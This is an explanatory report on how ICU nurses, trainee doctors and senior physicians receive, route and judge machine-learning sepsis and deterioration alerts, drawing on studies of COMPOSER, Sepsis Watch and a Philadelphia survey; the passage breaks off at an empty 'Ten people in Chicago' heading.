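# How ICU nurses, interns and senior physicians respond to predictive alerts

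## What is a predictive alert, and who in an ICU can act on it?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, such as those who are on ventilators, need a continuous drug infusion to maintain their blood pressure, or have just had major surgery. A predictive alert notifies the unit's staff when a computer model's estimate of a patient's risk crosses a set threshold. The risk may be of sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection), respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or death. If the alert works, it gives staff perhaps an hour or several to examine the patient, send blood tests, start treatment, or decide that nothing is wrong.

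It matters who receives the alert, because the nurse beside the patient usually cannot prescribe an antibiotic. The physician who can may be three beds away, a few months out of medical school, and answerable to a senior colleague who is asleep at home.

### The people on one shift

The clearest published staffing numbers come from Britain's Intensive Care Society. Its *Guidelines for the Provision of Intensive Care Services* (third version, January 2026) call for one nurse per patient at level 3, the most dependent grade, and one nurse for every two patients at level 2. They also call for a shift leader with no patients of their own, plus another unassigned nurse in units with more than ten beds. Medical cover should include one on-site doctor or advanced practitioner for every eight patients around the clock, and one consultant for every eight to twelve patients during the day.

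An imaginary unit with sixteen patients, half at each level, would therefore have twelve nurses at bedsides, two more nurses without assigned patients, two on-site doctors or practitioners, and two consultants in the daytime. Fourteen of these eighteen people are nurses, who ordinarily cannot prescribe. The four who can prescribe each cover eight patients. At night the consultants may go home, provided the one responsible for the unit can be back within 30 minutes.

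US training rules set no comparable numbers for doctors. *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), from ACGME, which accredits American residency programs, leaves each specialty to define a manageable load. The patient counts in the table below follow the British standards where those exist and rough custom elsewhere. Hospitals vary in what they let nurses and interns do.

| Role (British equivalent) | Patients | Sees first-hand | May order | Answers to |
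|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse (same) | One or two | The patient, nearly all shift: colour, breathing, agitation, response to each change in treatment | Adjusts drugs and oxygen within limits a prescriber has set; starts emergency measures | Charge nurse |
| Charge nurse (shift leader) | Whole unit, none personally | Staffing, free beds, the patients who worry the nurses | As the bedside nurse; can also move staff and summon doctors | Unit's lead nurse |
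| Intern (foundation doctor) | A handful, shared with a senior | Examinations on rounds and when a nurse calls; test results | Routine tests and drugs, under supervision | Resident, fellow, attending |
| Resident (senior house officer, later specialist registrar) | About eight | New admissions, patients who get worse, test results | Most tests, drugs and procedures | Fellow, attending |
| Fellow (senior specialist registrar) | Often the whole unit | The sickest patients; the juniors' work | Nearly everything | Attending |
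| Advanced practice provider (advanced critical care practitioner) | About eight | Much what a resident sees, but year after year in one unit | Tests and drugs within an agreed scope | Attending |
| Attending (consultant) | Eight to twelve by day | Every patient on rounds, the sickest more often | Everything, including admission, discharge and limits on treatment | Department and hospital |

In Britain, "senior house officer" is an old grade that people still mention in conversation, meaning roughly a doctor in the second to fourth year after medical school. A "specialist registrar" is a doctor in the longer specialty training that follows. Since 2024 British hospitals have used "resident doctor" for every doctor from the first year after medical school until they become a consultant, so a British study of "residents" may include people an American would call interns or fellows.

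An intern's authority also changes over the year. Under the ACGME rules, first-year physicians begin under direct supervision, with the supervisor physically present for the key parts of the encounter. They later move to indirect supervision, where the supervisor is elsewhere but immediately available. At the least strict level, oversight, someone reviews the work afterwards. Programs must tell residents which events require them to call a senior, and each resident must know the limits of their own authority. Local rules can be stricter. LSU GME's *X.A. Supervision and Accountability*, from a Louisiana training office, requires a supervisor within immediate reach of interns on hospital wards even after they have earned indirect supervision. In Britain, the Intensive Care Society's *Core Standards for Intensive Care Units* (2013) said that a foundation doctor should never be the only resident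 doctor on an ICU. An intern who receives an alert can therefore usually order a blood test alone, but often has to call someone before doing anything riskier.

Scope of practice also affects whom researchers ask about treatment. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from ICUs, and interviews with eleven, six of whom were nurses. The interviewers asked only physicians and advanced practice providers about treatment choices in a case of septic shock, because those decisions might lie outside a nurse's scope. In that study, as in most American work on alerts, "provider" means someone who can write orders.

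Nurses have some information about patients that prescribers have less of. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an ICU in Bristol, England. One doctor insisted on looking at patients from the end of the bed, because a delirious patient who needs constant calming can have good numbers. A nurse pointed out that a textbook blood pressure is abnormal for some patients. The study can't show how common such views are, because it covered only seven people in one hospital, none of them a consultant. But any model that uses only the electronic record will miss what staff know about a patient and haven't recorded. The person best placed to supply that information is usually a nurse, who can't write the order.

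### From measurements to a message

Developers start with the records of thousands of past patients and mark, for each moment in each stay, whether the crisis followed within some window, such as eight hours. A learning algorithm then looks for the combination of measurements that best separates the moments before a crisis from all the others. The simplest version, logistic regression, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. More complex models use sequences of readings, so they treat a systolic pressure (the upper of the two blood pressure numbers) that has fallen from 130 to 100 differently from one that has stayed at 100 all day. The Bristol staff said they also look for trends when they read charts.

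Once a hospital switches the model on, the software calculates a new risk score for each patient every few minutes or every hour. It uses the latest vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature) and laboratory results such as lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Many models add drugs and ventilator settings. If written notes are included, language software first turns a phrase like "drowsier than this morning" into numbers the model can use. The software sends a message when the score reaches a set threshold, so a score of 0.31 triggers one if the threshold is 0.30 but not if it is 0.35. When a score falls short, staff can see how close it came only if the screen also displays the raw score. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes one working system of this kind, BEACON, which warns of circulatory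 and respiratory failure in the ICU of Bern's university hospital.

A predictive alert depends on the data fed into it. "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs," an emergency physician told Darla and colleagues. The score changes if a sensor slips off a finger or someone enters a weight in pounds in a field for kilograms.

A fixed-rule alert involves no learning. Someone sets a condition in advance, such as a heart rate above 130 together with a systolic pressure below 90, and the alert fires whenever it is met. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of thirty years of research, describes older hospital decision support as drug interaction checks, dosing aids and threshold alarms that did not adapt and gave no measure of their own uncertainty.

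A nurse can check an alert from a fixed rule in seconds by looking at the monitor. A learned model's score of 0.31 may rest on forty inputs, none of them alarming by itself. The model can therefore give a warning before any single number looks bad, but the warning is hard to verify. Much of the older evidence on how staff respond to alerts comes from fixed rules. It probably applies well to questions about interruptions and false alarms, and less well to how people judge a score they cannot reconstruct.

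### Why most alerts from a decent model are false

Suppose a unit's records cover 1,000 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift), and 40 of them contain a crisis. The model sends at most one alert per patient-shift. It flags 80% of the patient-shifts with a crisis and 10% of those without one.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| No alert | 8 | 864 | 872 |
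| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, is 32 out of 128, or 25%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Quiet patient-shifts outnumber crises by 24 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them swamps the true alerts. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (catch rate × crisis rate) ÷ [(catch rate × crisis rate) + (false-flag rate × (1 − crisis rate))]

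On a general ward with only 10 crises per 1,000 patient-shifts, the same model produces 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 7%. Irritation with an alert on the wards is therefore only limited evidence of how the same alert would fare in an ICU, where crises are more common.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more crises. If a stricter setting caught 60% of crises and wrongly flagged 5% of cases without one, the ICU would get 24 true alerts and 48 false ones. One alert in three would be right, and the model would miss 16 crises instead of 8.

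The number of alerts a clinician sees also depends on their job. If every alert in the original setting went to everyone covering the patient, a bedside nurse with one patient and 150 shifts a year would see about 19 alerts a year, of which 5 would be right. A physician covering eight patients over the same shifts would see about 154, of which 38 would be right. A trainee spending one month in the unit, working 20 shifts with eight patients, would see about 20 alerts in total. All three would find it hard to judge from memory how good the model is, especially the nurse and the trainee, who see so few alerts.

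### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists judging pictures of skin lesions. That setting is very different from an ICU, but their terms are useful there too. Trust is a belief about the system, which they define, following the engineers Lee and See, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, specifically how far a person's actions follow the tool.

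Clinicians' opinions of an alert can differ from how they respond to it. A nurse may think an alert worthless but still go to the bedside every time because unit policy requires it, while a resident may praise the model in a questionnaire and dismiss its alerts at four in the morning. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, warns that reliance can vary independently of the confidence clinicians report, so attitude surveys are weak evidence of how clinicians behave.

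Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means disregarding it when it is right. Definitions of appropriate reliance differ. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes it as confidence that tracks the system's actual reliability. Küper and colleagues also require the person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A physician who gives every alert in the invented unit a one-in-four chance of being right fully meets the first definition. To meet the second, the physician has to look at the patients to separate the 32 correct alerts from the 96 false ones.

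A raw count of dismissed alerts is not very informative, for the same reason. Someone who dismissed all 128 would be right three times in four, but would also have ignored 32 patients heading for a crisis. An alert that is right a quarter of the time is a decent reason to examine a patient but a poor reason to start a risky treatment without seeing them first. One of the Bristol doctors similarly told Clark and colleagues that an alert would prompt a second look, but that the doctor would not act on it alone.

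Automation bias is the narrower failure of following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. A resident shows automation bias if they order a litre of fluid because of a false alert while an X-ray on the screen shows lungs already full of fluid. Believing a false alert when no available evidence contradicts it is a mistake, but not automation bias.

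Staff can also be misled when no alert comes. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) classes both as automation bias. In the invented unit, errors of omission could occur in the 8 crises among the 872 patient-shifts without an alert. A nurse who sees a grey, sweating patient and waits because no message has come is treating the lack of an alert as advice not to act. Studies that start from an alert and record what follows cannot detect these errors.

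Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. It is the decline in attention that follows too many alerts and too many wrong ones. Wong and colleagues link it to low trust and to prescribers overriding medication warnings.

### Three kinds of trust

People differ in how much they trust the same tool, and one person's trust varies from day to day. In a 2015 review of 127 studies of people working with automated systems, Hoff and Bashir sorted this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is the general readiness to trust machines that a person has before using the tool. Küper and colleagues treat the propensity to trust technology, which is very close to dispositional trust, as a fixed trait. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how sick the patient is, how busy the shift is and how sure the clinician already feels. Learned trust comes from experience with this tool or earlier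 ones.

Darla and colleagues applied the model to their Emory respondents. Of the 57, 43 said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, but only 25 said they would for a critically ill patient in the ICU. The researchers attributed that drop to situational trust, and some interviewees' weariness at the label "AI" to learned trust. Both interpretations are plausible, but respondents considered imagined cases at a single point in time, so the survey could not track how their trust changed.

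The layers complicate any claim that "experience" raises or lowers trust. Long clinical experience may make physicians surer of their own judgment, which would lower situational trust, while months of working with a good alert should raise learned trust. A consultant of 25 years' standing who first used the alert last week has almost no experience with it, whereas a nurse two years into the job may have worked with it on every shift. Researchers cannot separate these effects if they record only job titles or years since qualification.

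## Who gets the alert first, and how does it reach someone who can treat the patient?

How much practice anyone gets with an alert depends largely on routing, meaning who receives it and in what form. Routing also determines how many people have to act between a score crossing the threshold and a nurse starting an antibiotic. *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis*, a 2019 review, still listed the choice of recipient among the questions for future research. Hospitals have had to choose anyway, and their choices vary.

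### Four routes from a score to a treatment

Imagine an ICU patient whose score crosses the threshold at ten past two in the morning.

If the alert goes to the bedside nurse, it usually appears in the electronic record when the nurse next opens the patient's chart. The nurse looks at the patient and decides whether a prescriber needs to know. If so, the nurse calls the intern or resident, who may have to call a senior physician before ordering treatment. The nurse then receives the order and gives the drug. Many alerts go no further than the nurse, and hospitals that choose this route want that, because each false alert a nurse discards spares a prescriber an interruption.

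A hospital can also send all its alerts to a rapid response nurse, an experienced nurse who covers many units and goes to patients who are getting worse. This nurse watches a list of patients on a tablet, reads the chart of anyone the model has flagged and telephones the responsible physician. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment, the nurse follows up until it has been given. A physician is unlikely to miss a telephone call, but the caller often hasn't seen the patient. Some ICUs give a similar job to one of their own nurses. At Mayo Clinic's 54-bed ICU in Jacksonville, Florida, alerts in 2015 usually went by pager to the nursing team leader, who decided whether to call the rapid response team, according to Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*.

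A passive flag is an icon or coloured mark on a screen that prescribers already use, as in the sepsis system TREWS. It doesn't interrupt anyone. A resident who notices it can examine the patient and write the order without anyone relaying a message, but a resident who is busy putting in a central line won't notice it.

A pop-up can appear to whoever opens the chart, as one at Penn State did. That person might be a nurse recording urine output, an intern checking a potassium result or a visiting cardiologist. The people who open charts most often therefore see the most alerts, whether or not they can act on them. Each may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

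### COMPOSER: nurses as the filter

On 7 December 2022 the University of California San Diego switched on a sepsis alert for the nurses in its two emergency departments. The alert uses COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score updates every hour and that the alert appears when a nurse opens the chart, along with the measurements that contributed most. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already in progress, or that they will notify the physician immediately. A nurse who chooses to notify the physician can open a secure chat with them from the same window.

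The team chose nurses because they open charts all the time. An emergency physician there may have 15 to 20 patients at once, so a message that appears only in an open chart could go unseen for a long while.

Nurses chose to notify a physician for about 55% of alerts and closed about 6% without answering. The 55% is a count of on-screen selections, so it measures what nurses said they would do. For most of the remaining alerts, nurses chose one of the other two answers. One of these was that treatment was already under way, so the remaining 45% should not all be counted as rejections.

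Among patients who had sepsis, the time to antibiotics differed widely with the nurse's answer. For an 80-year-old man with several other illnesses, the researchers' regression predicted antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse had promised to notify a physician, and 14.5 hours if the nurse had suspected no infection. Boussina and colleagues say faster antibiotics could plausibly explain the fall in deaths they observed. But nurses presumably promised to call about the patients who looked sickest, whom physicians tend to treat sooner anyway. The regression adjusted for age, other illnesses and an organ failure score, which capture only part of how sick someone looks.

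The same comparison shows a weakness of this route, because some patients whose nurses suspected no infection did have sepsis. When a nurse reported no suspected infection, the system also blocked further alerts for eight hours. An early judgment, perhaps made before the blood tests came back, could therefore keep everyone from getting later warnings based on better evidence.

The researchers compared 5,065 sepsis patients treated before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 treated in the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 more survivors.

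The 11.4% is a projection from a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the months before the launch, adjusting for season, patient numbers, age, COVID-19 and other factors. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the plain before-and-after fall was 0.8 points. Patients with sepsis do worse in winter, and the alert ran from December to April, so it is reasonable to expect higher mortality than the two-year average. Still, more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the projection being right. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients. The study also had no comparison group from the same months, and the new alert and the months of staff training for it could have made staff think harder about sepsis regardless of the model's scores.

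In Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), Andre Holder, a physician who studies prediction models, had no major concerns about the study's method and thought its design was well suited to measuring real-world benefit. Holder was not involved in the study but had previously published with several of its researchers. The result is encouraging, but a randomized trial could still overturn it.

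Results from emergency departments and wards probably overstate what the same arrangement would achieve in an ICU. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 36 studies, found that sepsis alerts were associated with a 32% lower risk of death in emergency departments and a 29% lower risk on wards. In ICUs the reduction was 10%, with a confidence interval from a 27% reduction to an 11% increase. One likely reason is that an ICU nurse with one or two patients misses less that an alert could catch.

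Each San Diego nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. In earlier tests at the same sensitivity, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, so a typical nurse would have received one correct alert every three months. The nurses' pattern of answers stayed steady over the five months, but with so few alerts, alert fatigue had little opportunity to develop.

### Sepsis Watch: a nurse with a telephone

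Before Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used a pop-up alert. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that it fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The clinicians planning Sepsis Watch concluded that front-line staff who were tired of alerts should not receive more of them.

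Duke chose rapid response nurses to receive its sepsis alerts first. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, cite earlier research in which rapid response teams sped up escalation and improved sepsis care. All of Duke's rapid response nurses also worked in critical care and knew sepsis well. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, points out that the attending physicians who normally diagnose sepsis had no time to watch another app.

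The system went live in the emergency department in November 2018. A deep learning model scores every patient each hour for the chance of sepsis within four hours, and a score above 60% turns the patient's card red on the nurse's tablet. At that threshold, one in five red cards is correct. A separate fixed rule runs every five minutes and turns the card black if the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. For each red or black card, the nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency attending, but may not diagnose sepsis or start treatment. If the attending decides to treat, the nurse tracks the sepsis bundle, a standard set of tests and treatments with deadlines at three and six hours.

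On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk. The person holding the tablet for a 12-hour shift had about ten patients to call about, three or four of them because of the model's prediction. A San Diego nurse would have received three or four predictive alerts in two months.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the rapid response nurses and seven emergency attendings in early 2019. Four of the fifteen had helped to develop the system, which may have made the accounts more favorable.

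Nurses often waited for test results or notes to appear before calling the attending, because they felt uncomfortable ringing about a patient whose chart was nearly empty. But the model predicts only four hours ahead, and in the months before the launch, half of Duke's emergency patients with sepsis met the criteria within about two hours of arriving. Reaching the physician could take another hour or two if, for example, the attending was running a resuscitation. Most of the warning time could pass before anyone discussed the patient.

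When the call did go through, the physician sometimes asked why the score was high. "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way," one nurse told the interviewers. The designers had deliberately chosen accuracy over explanations, reasoning that sepsis is treated in much the same way whatever its cause. That reasoning holds for treatment, but at the time of the call the physician is still deciding whether the patient has sepsis, which is when an explanation would help most.

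Since nurses couldn't explain the score, they had to persuade physicians by other means. They began calls by asking whether it was a good time, and mentioned something from the chart to show they had read it. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call and avoided calling just before a shift change. If the physician disagreed, some nurses let the matter drop because they were working from a screen, while the physician had seen the patient in person. One nurse thought that knowing the physician from working in the same room would have made it easier to press for antibiotics.

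Physicians also complained that the calls were disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. One said that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This is plausible because the model's inputs include clinicians' own actions, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics, which Sendak and colleagues included because they improved its predictions. When a physician acts on a suspicion of sepsis, those actions can raise the score and lead to a call about what the physician already suspects. The attending also had to find the resident and the patient's nurse to pass the message on.

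Even so, physicians preferred the calls to pop-ups, which they admitted they were more likely to ignore. Duke later stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. It also had the rapid response nurse call the patient's nurse directly about overdue treatments, instead of calling a charge nurse who was supposed to pass the message on.

Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish followed the project from before its launch. She examined its development in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), then studied its use with Watkins in *Repairing Innovation*. Elish and Watkins argue that a new system breaks existing working arrangements and that somebody has to repair them. At Duke, most of the repair fell to the rapid response nurses. Hao quotes one nurse whose first reaction to the plan was "Are you kidding me?" The nurses had to manage the hierarchy between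 nurses and physicians while controlling their own tone and irritation, and Elish and Watkins think hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this work. The nurses also drew on what they knew of the team's schedules, which Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes too.

Hao also reports that nurses settled on one call a day about several patients, at a quiet time for physicians. If that was common practice, it would have defeated the purpose of an hourly score. Sandhu and colleagues, who interviewed the nurses, mention grouped calls but no daily limit, and their account is probably safer to rely on. Either way, when a nurse holds alerts to avoid annoying a physician, the physician has less time to act on the warning.

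Managers at Duke believed that sepsis care had improved dramatically, but it is unclear how much of any benefit came from the model. Royer (2020) notes in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the ethnography, that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the frequent calls had simply kept sepsis in physicians' minds. Calls from a nurse about patients picked by a much cruder rule might have had some of the same effect, but nobody at Duke compared the two.

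The findings about hierarchy and unexplained scores probably apply in an ICU too, since a nurse anywhere may have to justify a score to someone senior. Long waits for data are less likely there, because ICU charts fill up continuously and the bedside nurse can look at the patient. The model's developers neither trained nor tested it on ICU patients, so its information sheet warns against using it in an ICU without further evaluation.

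### Alerts that wait on a screen

The most direct ICU evidence on how to deliver an alert comes from a small study at Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, in February 2015. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* (Harrison, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2017) compared text pages with an icon on the medical ICU's patient display. The icon turned yellow when software detected severe sepsis and green when the team had completed the three-hour bundle. The twelve participants were five advanced practice providers, three attendings, two fellows and two third-year residents. None of the unit's six interns joined, and the researchers did not recruit bedside nurses. Participants were to answer every alert by email.

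| | On-screen icon | Text page |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 148 | 156 |
| Acknowledged | 5 (3%) | 80 (51%) |
| Median time to acknowledge | 274 minutes | 2 minutes |

The researchers had expected the icon to produce the faster response, but it drew only five responses, so they did not formally test this. All five came from three advanced practice providers, and no physician responded to an icon.

The gap is very large, but the comparison was uneven. The icons concerned real patients, whereas the text pages were simulated alerts that the researchers sent at random, up to three per shift. A green icon gave a busy clinician little reason to write an email, and a clinician could easily see a yellow one, treat the patient and never report it. A reply to a page shows only that the person read it. So the study supports the conclusion that clinicians notice a page quickly and can't be relied on to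 answer an icon, but not that paging gets patients treated sooner. Participants preferred pages for urgent alerts but rated the icon slightly less disruptive.

Requiring nurses to answer an alert ensures a response, but it also makes them respond when the patient is already being treated. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five physicians and one ICU nurse who had used the sepsis module sold with Epic's medical records software. An emergency physician said that relying on it would put the department three to four hours behind its own diagnoses. The alert often came after the physician had recorded sepsis and ordered the antibiotics. Nurses still had to acknowledge it by choosing an answer such as "treatments already initiated" or "notified physician". They could silence it temporarily (one participant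 thought for 15 or 30 minutes), but then it fired again.

In this case, someone else had already made the diagnosis, and by then the response couldn't change anything. The study included only six people, recruited through personal contacts, so it can't establish how common this is, and the researchers were designing a rival tool. Still, the late alert is consistent with the Duke physician's complaint about blood cultures. COMPOSER's team tried to avoid the problem by blocking alerts for patients who had already started the sepsis bundle. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, Gabriel Wardi, one of the San Diego researchers, explained that an alert adds little once the team can see that a patient clearly has sepsis.

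### Twenty beds and ten nurses

To see how routing works inside one ICU, suppose the hypothetical model from earlier runs in a unit with 20 occupied beds and ten bedside nurses, each caring for two patients. At the same crisis and error rates, it produces about 2.6 alerts a shift across the unit, of which 0.6 are correct. It misses one crisis about every six shifts.

A bedside nurse who receives only their own patients' alerts sees one about every four shifts and a correct one about every sixteen. A resident covering all 20 beds sees every alert if the hospital sends them to prescribers. (British standards call for more doctors than that, but units don't always meet them.)

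| Who receives the alerts | Patients | Alerts per shift | Period | Alerts seen | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | 2 | 0.26 | 150 shifts, about a year | 38 | 10 |
| Resident on a one-month rotation | 20 | 2.6 | 20 shifts | 51 | 13 |
| Dedicated nurse | 20 | 2.6 | 150 shifts, about a year | 384 | 96 |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the bedside nurse spends ten minutes on alerts every four shifts, which is hardly noticeable. The resident spends nearly half an hour every shift, in two or three interruptions, on top of all the other calls. The resident could therefore be right to complain about too many alerts, and the nurse could be right to see no problem with the same tool.

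Letting nurses screen the alerts reduces the resident's load. If they passed on 55%, the resident would get 1.4 calls a shift. If they dropped only false alerts, 45% of those calls would be right and the resident would get every true alert. If they chose no better than chance, only 25% of the calls would be right, and the nurses would drop a true alert about every three or four shifts. The San Diego data can't show where real nurses fall between these extremes, because the researchers did not analyse the alerts for patients who turned out not to have sepsis. A resident who gets only screened alerts also learns how reliable the nurses and the model are together, which may be quite different from how reliable the model is alone.

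A formula gives a sense of how long it takes to learn whether the tool is right. If a tool is right with probability *p*, the share of correct alerts that someone sees among *n* of them will usually lie within this distance of *p*:

margin ≈ 2 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

If *p* is 25%, the 38 alerts a bedside nurse sees in a year give a margin of 14 percentage points, so even a nurse who kept perfect records could have seen anywhere from 11% to 39% of them turn out correct. The resident's month gives a margin of 12 points. The dedicated nurse's year gives a margin of about 4 points, which is enough to distinguish a tool that is right a quarter of the time from one that is right a third of the time.

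Early experience is even less reliable. A nurse needs about 20 shifts to receive five alerts, and there is a 24% chance that all five will be false. Two or three of the ten nurses would therefore spend their first couple of months without seeing a correct alert, as far as they could tell. Another nurse might get two correct alerts in the first week and form a different opinion of the tool, even though none of them had been careless.

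The calculation also depends on people finding out what happened, and often they don't. A nurse who gets an alert near the end of a shift hands the patient over before it is clear whether the crisis will come. Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look false, as when an antibiotic given at half past two prevents the crisis. Sendak and colleagues raise this as a problem for retraining the model, and it is equally a problem for a nurse trying to learn from memory.

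Duke's physicians did not know which sepsis cases they had missed but Sepsis Watch had detected, and they asked for that information. The hospital did send its rapid response nurses a weekly report with eight measures, four on patient volume and four on how promptly staff completed the bundle, but none showed the share of red cards that had turned out to be right.

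## Do nurses and physicians judge the same alert differently?

Nurses and physicians often disagree about whether an alert was useful, even for the same patient on the same afternoon. Nurses usually judge alerts more favorably. But the gap varies widely between hospitals and nearly disappears in some, so it probably depends more on how a hospital uses its alert than on any lasting difference between the professions.

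### The Philadelphia survey

*Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (2019) provides the most direct comparison. It studied EWS 2.0, a machine-learning sepsis alert for patients outside the ICU, which a University of Pennsylvania hospital in Philadelphia had been using for five months. In November and December 2016, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the patient's nurse and the responsible provider within six hours of each alert, and another after two days. For the 362 alerts, 180 nurses and 107 providers answered the first questionnaire.

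| | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis when the alert came | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new when they responded | 24% | 13% |
| Said the alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

More than half of each group said the alert had left their estimate of the patient's risk unchanged. So even the nurses were lukewarm.

Thirty percent of nurses but 9% of providers thought the alert had changed a patient's management, which is odd because each patient has only one course of treatment. This may be partly because the two groups were describing partly different patients, since only half of the nurses and 30% of the providers replied. "Management" probably also means different things to them. People who liked the alert mentioned closer monitoring and better communication within the team. A nurse might count an extra set of vital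 signs as a change in management, but a physician reviewing the orders wouldn't see it.

Missing replies seem unlikely to explain the gap between nurses and providers. If the nurses who answered were typical, more than half of the providers who didn't answer would need to have found the alert helpful for the two groups to match, but only 16% of the providers who did answer found it helpful.

An earlier conference abstract, on a smaller set of 247 alerts, reported similar results. In it, 40% of nurses and 13% of providers called the alert helpful, and 28% of nurses and 6% of providers said it changed management. The share of providers who called it helpful rose to 33% after two days, perhaps because some patients had by then developed the illness the model predicted. But only 30 of the 83 providers answered twice, and they may have been the ones with something to report.

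None of these patients was in an ICU. ICU nurses miss fewer problems that an alert could catch, so the gap could well be smaller there.

### Where the gap narrows

By contrast, nurses and providers in San Diego's emergency departments, where COMPOSER runs, did not differ significantly in how useful they found the alert (P = 0.449). For *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2024) messaged staff who were caring for a patient with an alert between May and September 2023, and 34 nurses, 76 physicians and 4 advanced practice providers answered. The researchers conclude that nurses saw more benefit, but this comparison doesn't support that. With 114 answers, a gap as wide as Philadelphia's would have had roughly an 80% chance of reaching significance, so the true gap in San Diego is probably narrower.

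In Philadelphia, providers were three times as likely as nurses to think the patient already had sepsis. In San Diego, however, nurses suspected sepsis more often than providers did, both before and after the alert.

The two groups' judgments are hard to compare because nurses got a pop-up, while providers got only a flag on the department's patient board. A pop-up is harder to miss, which could make it seem either more useful or more annoying. And because COMPOSER sends no alert once treatment has begun, San Diego's physicians saw fewer of the late warnings that irritate prescribers elsewhere. That may be the main reason they judged the alerts no more harshly than the nurses did.

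The closest thing to an ICU comparison is *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024), which studied a fixed rule, not a learned model, in the pediatric ICU at the University of Michigan. The software adds up points for abnormal or changing vital signs and triggers an alert when the total reaches 32. The nurse must then answer seven questions about things such as the child's alertness, circulation and urine output, and whether the family is worried. If the answers score four or more, the software pages the resident or nurse practitioner to a "huddle" at the bedside. A nurse who is extremely concerned can trigger the huddle with that answer alone.

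The software issued 1,820 alerts over two three-month periods, beginning in November 2019 and November 2020. Nurses completed 1,035 of the question forms, which led to 40 huddles in the first period and 12 in the second. The researchers also surveyed staff in November 2020, and 92 of the 147 nurses and 39 of the 89 residents and nurse practitioners responded. The survey did not include fellows or attendings.

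Nurses and providers were about equally likely to report changes in care: 45% of nurses said the process led to changes, and 44% of providers said the huddle did. But while 65% of nurses thought the process picked out the right patients, only 26% of providers thought sepsis was definitely or probably identified at the huddle. The questions were worded differently, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Among providers, 82% also said the huddle usually came after the team had already recognised sepsis and started treatment.

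So a huddle can change the treatment even when it comes too late to make the diagnosis, presumably because it brings the nurse and the prescriber to the same bed for ten minutes. A provider who judges the alert as a detector will think it poor, but a nurse has more reason to like it if she or he sees it as a way of getting the prescriber to the bedside. Of the nurses, 73% said the huddle addressed their concerns.

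### Ten people in Chicago

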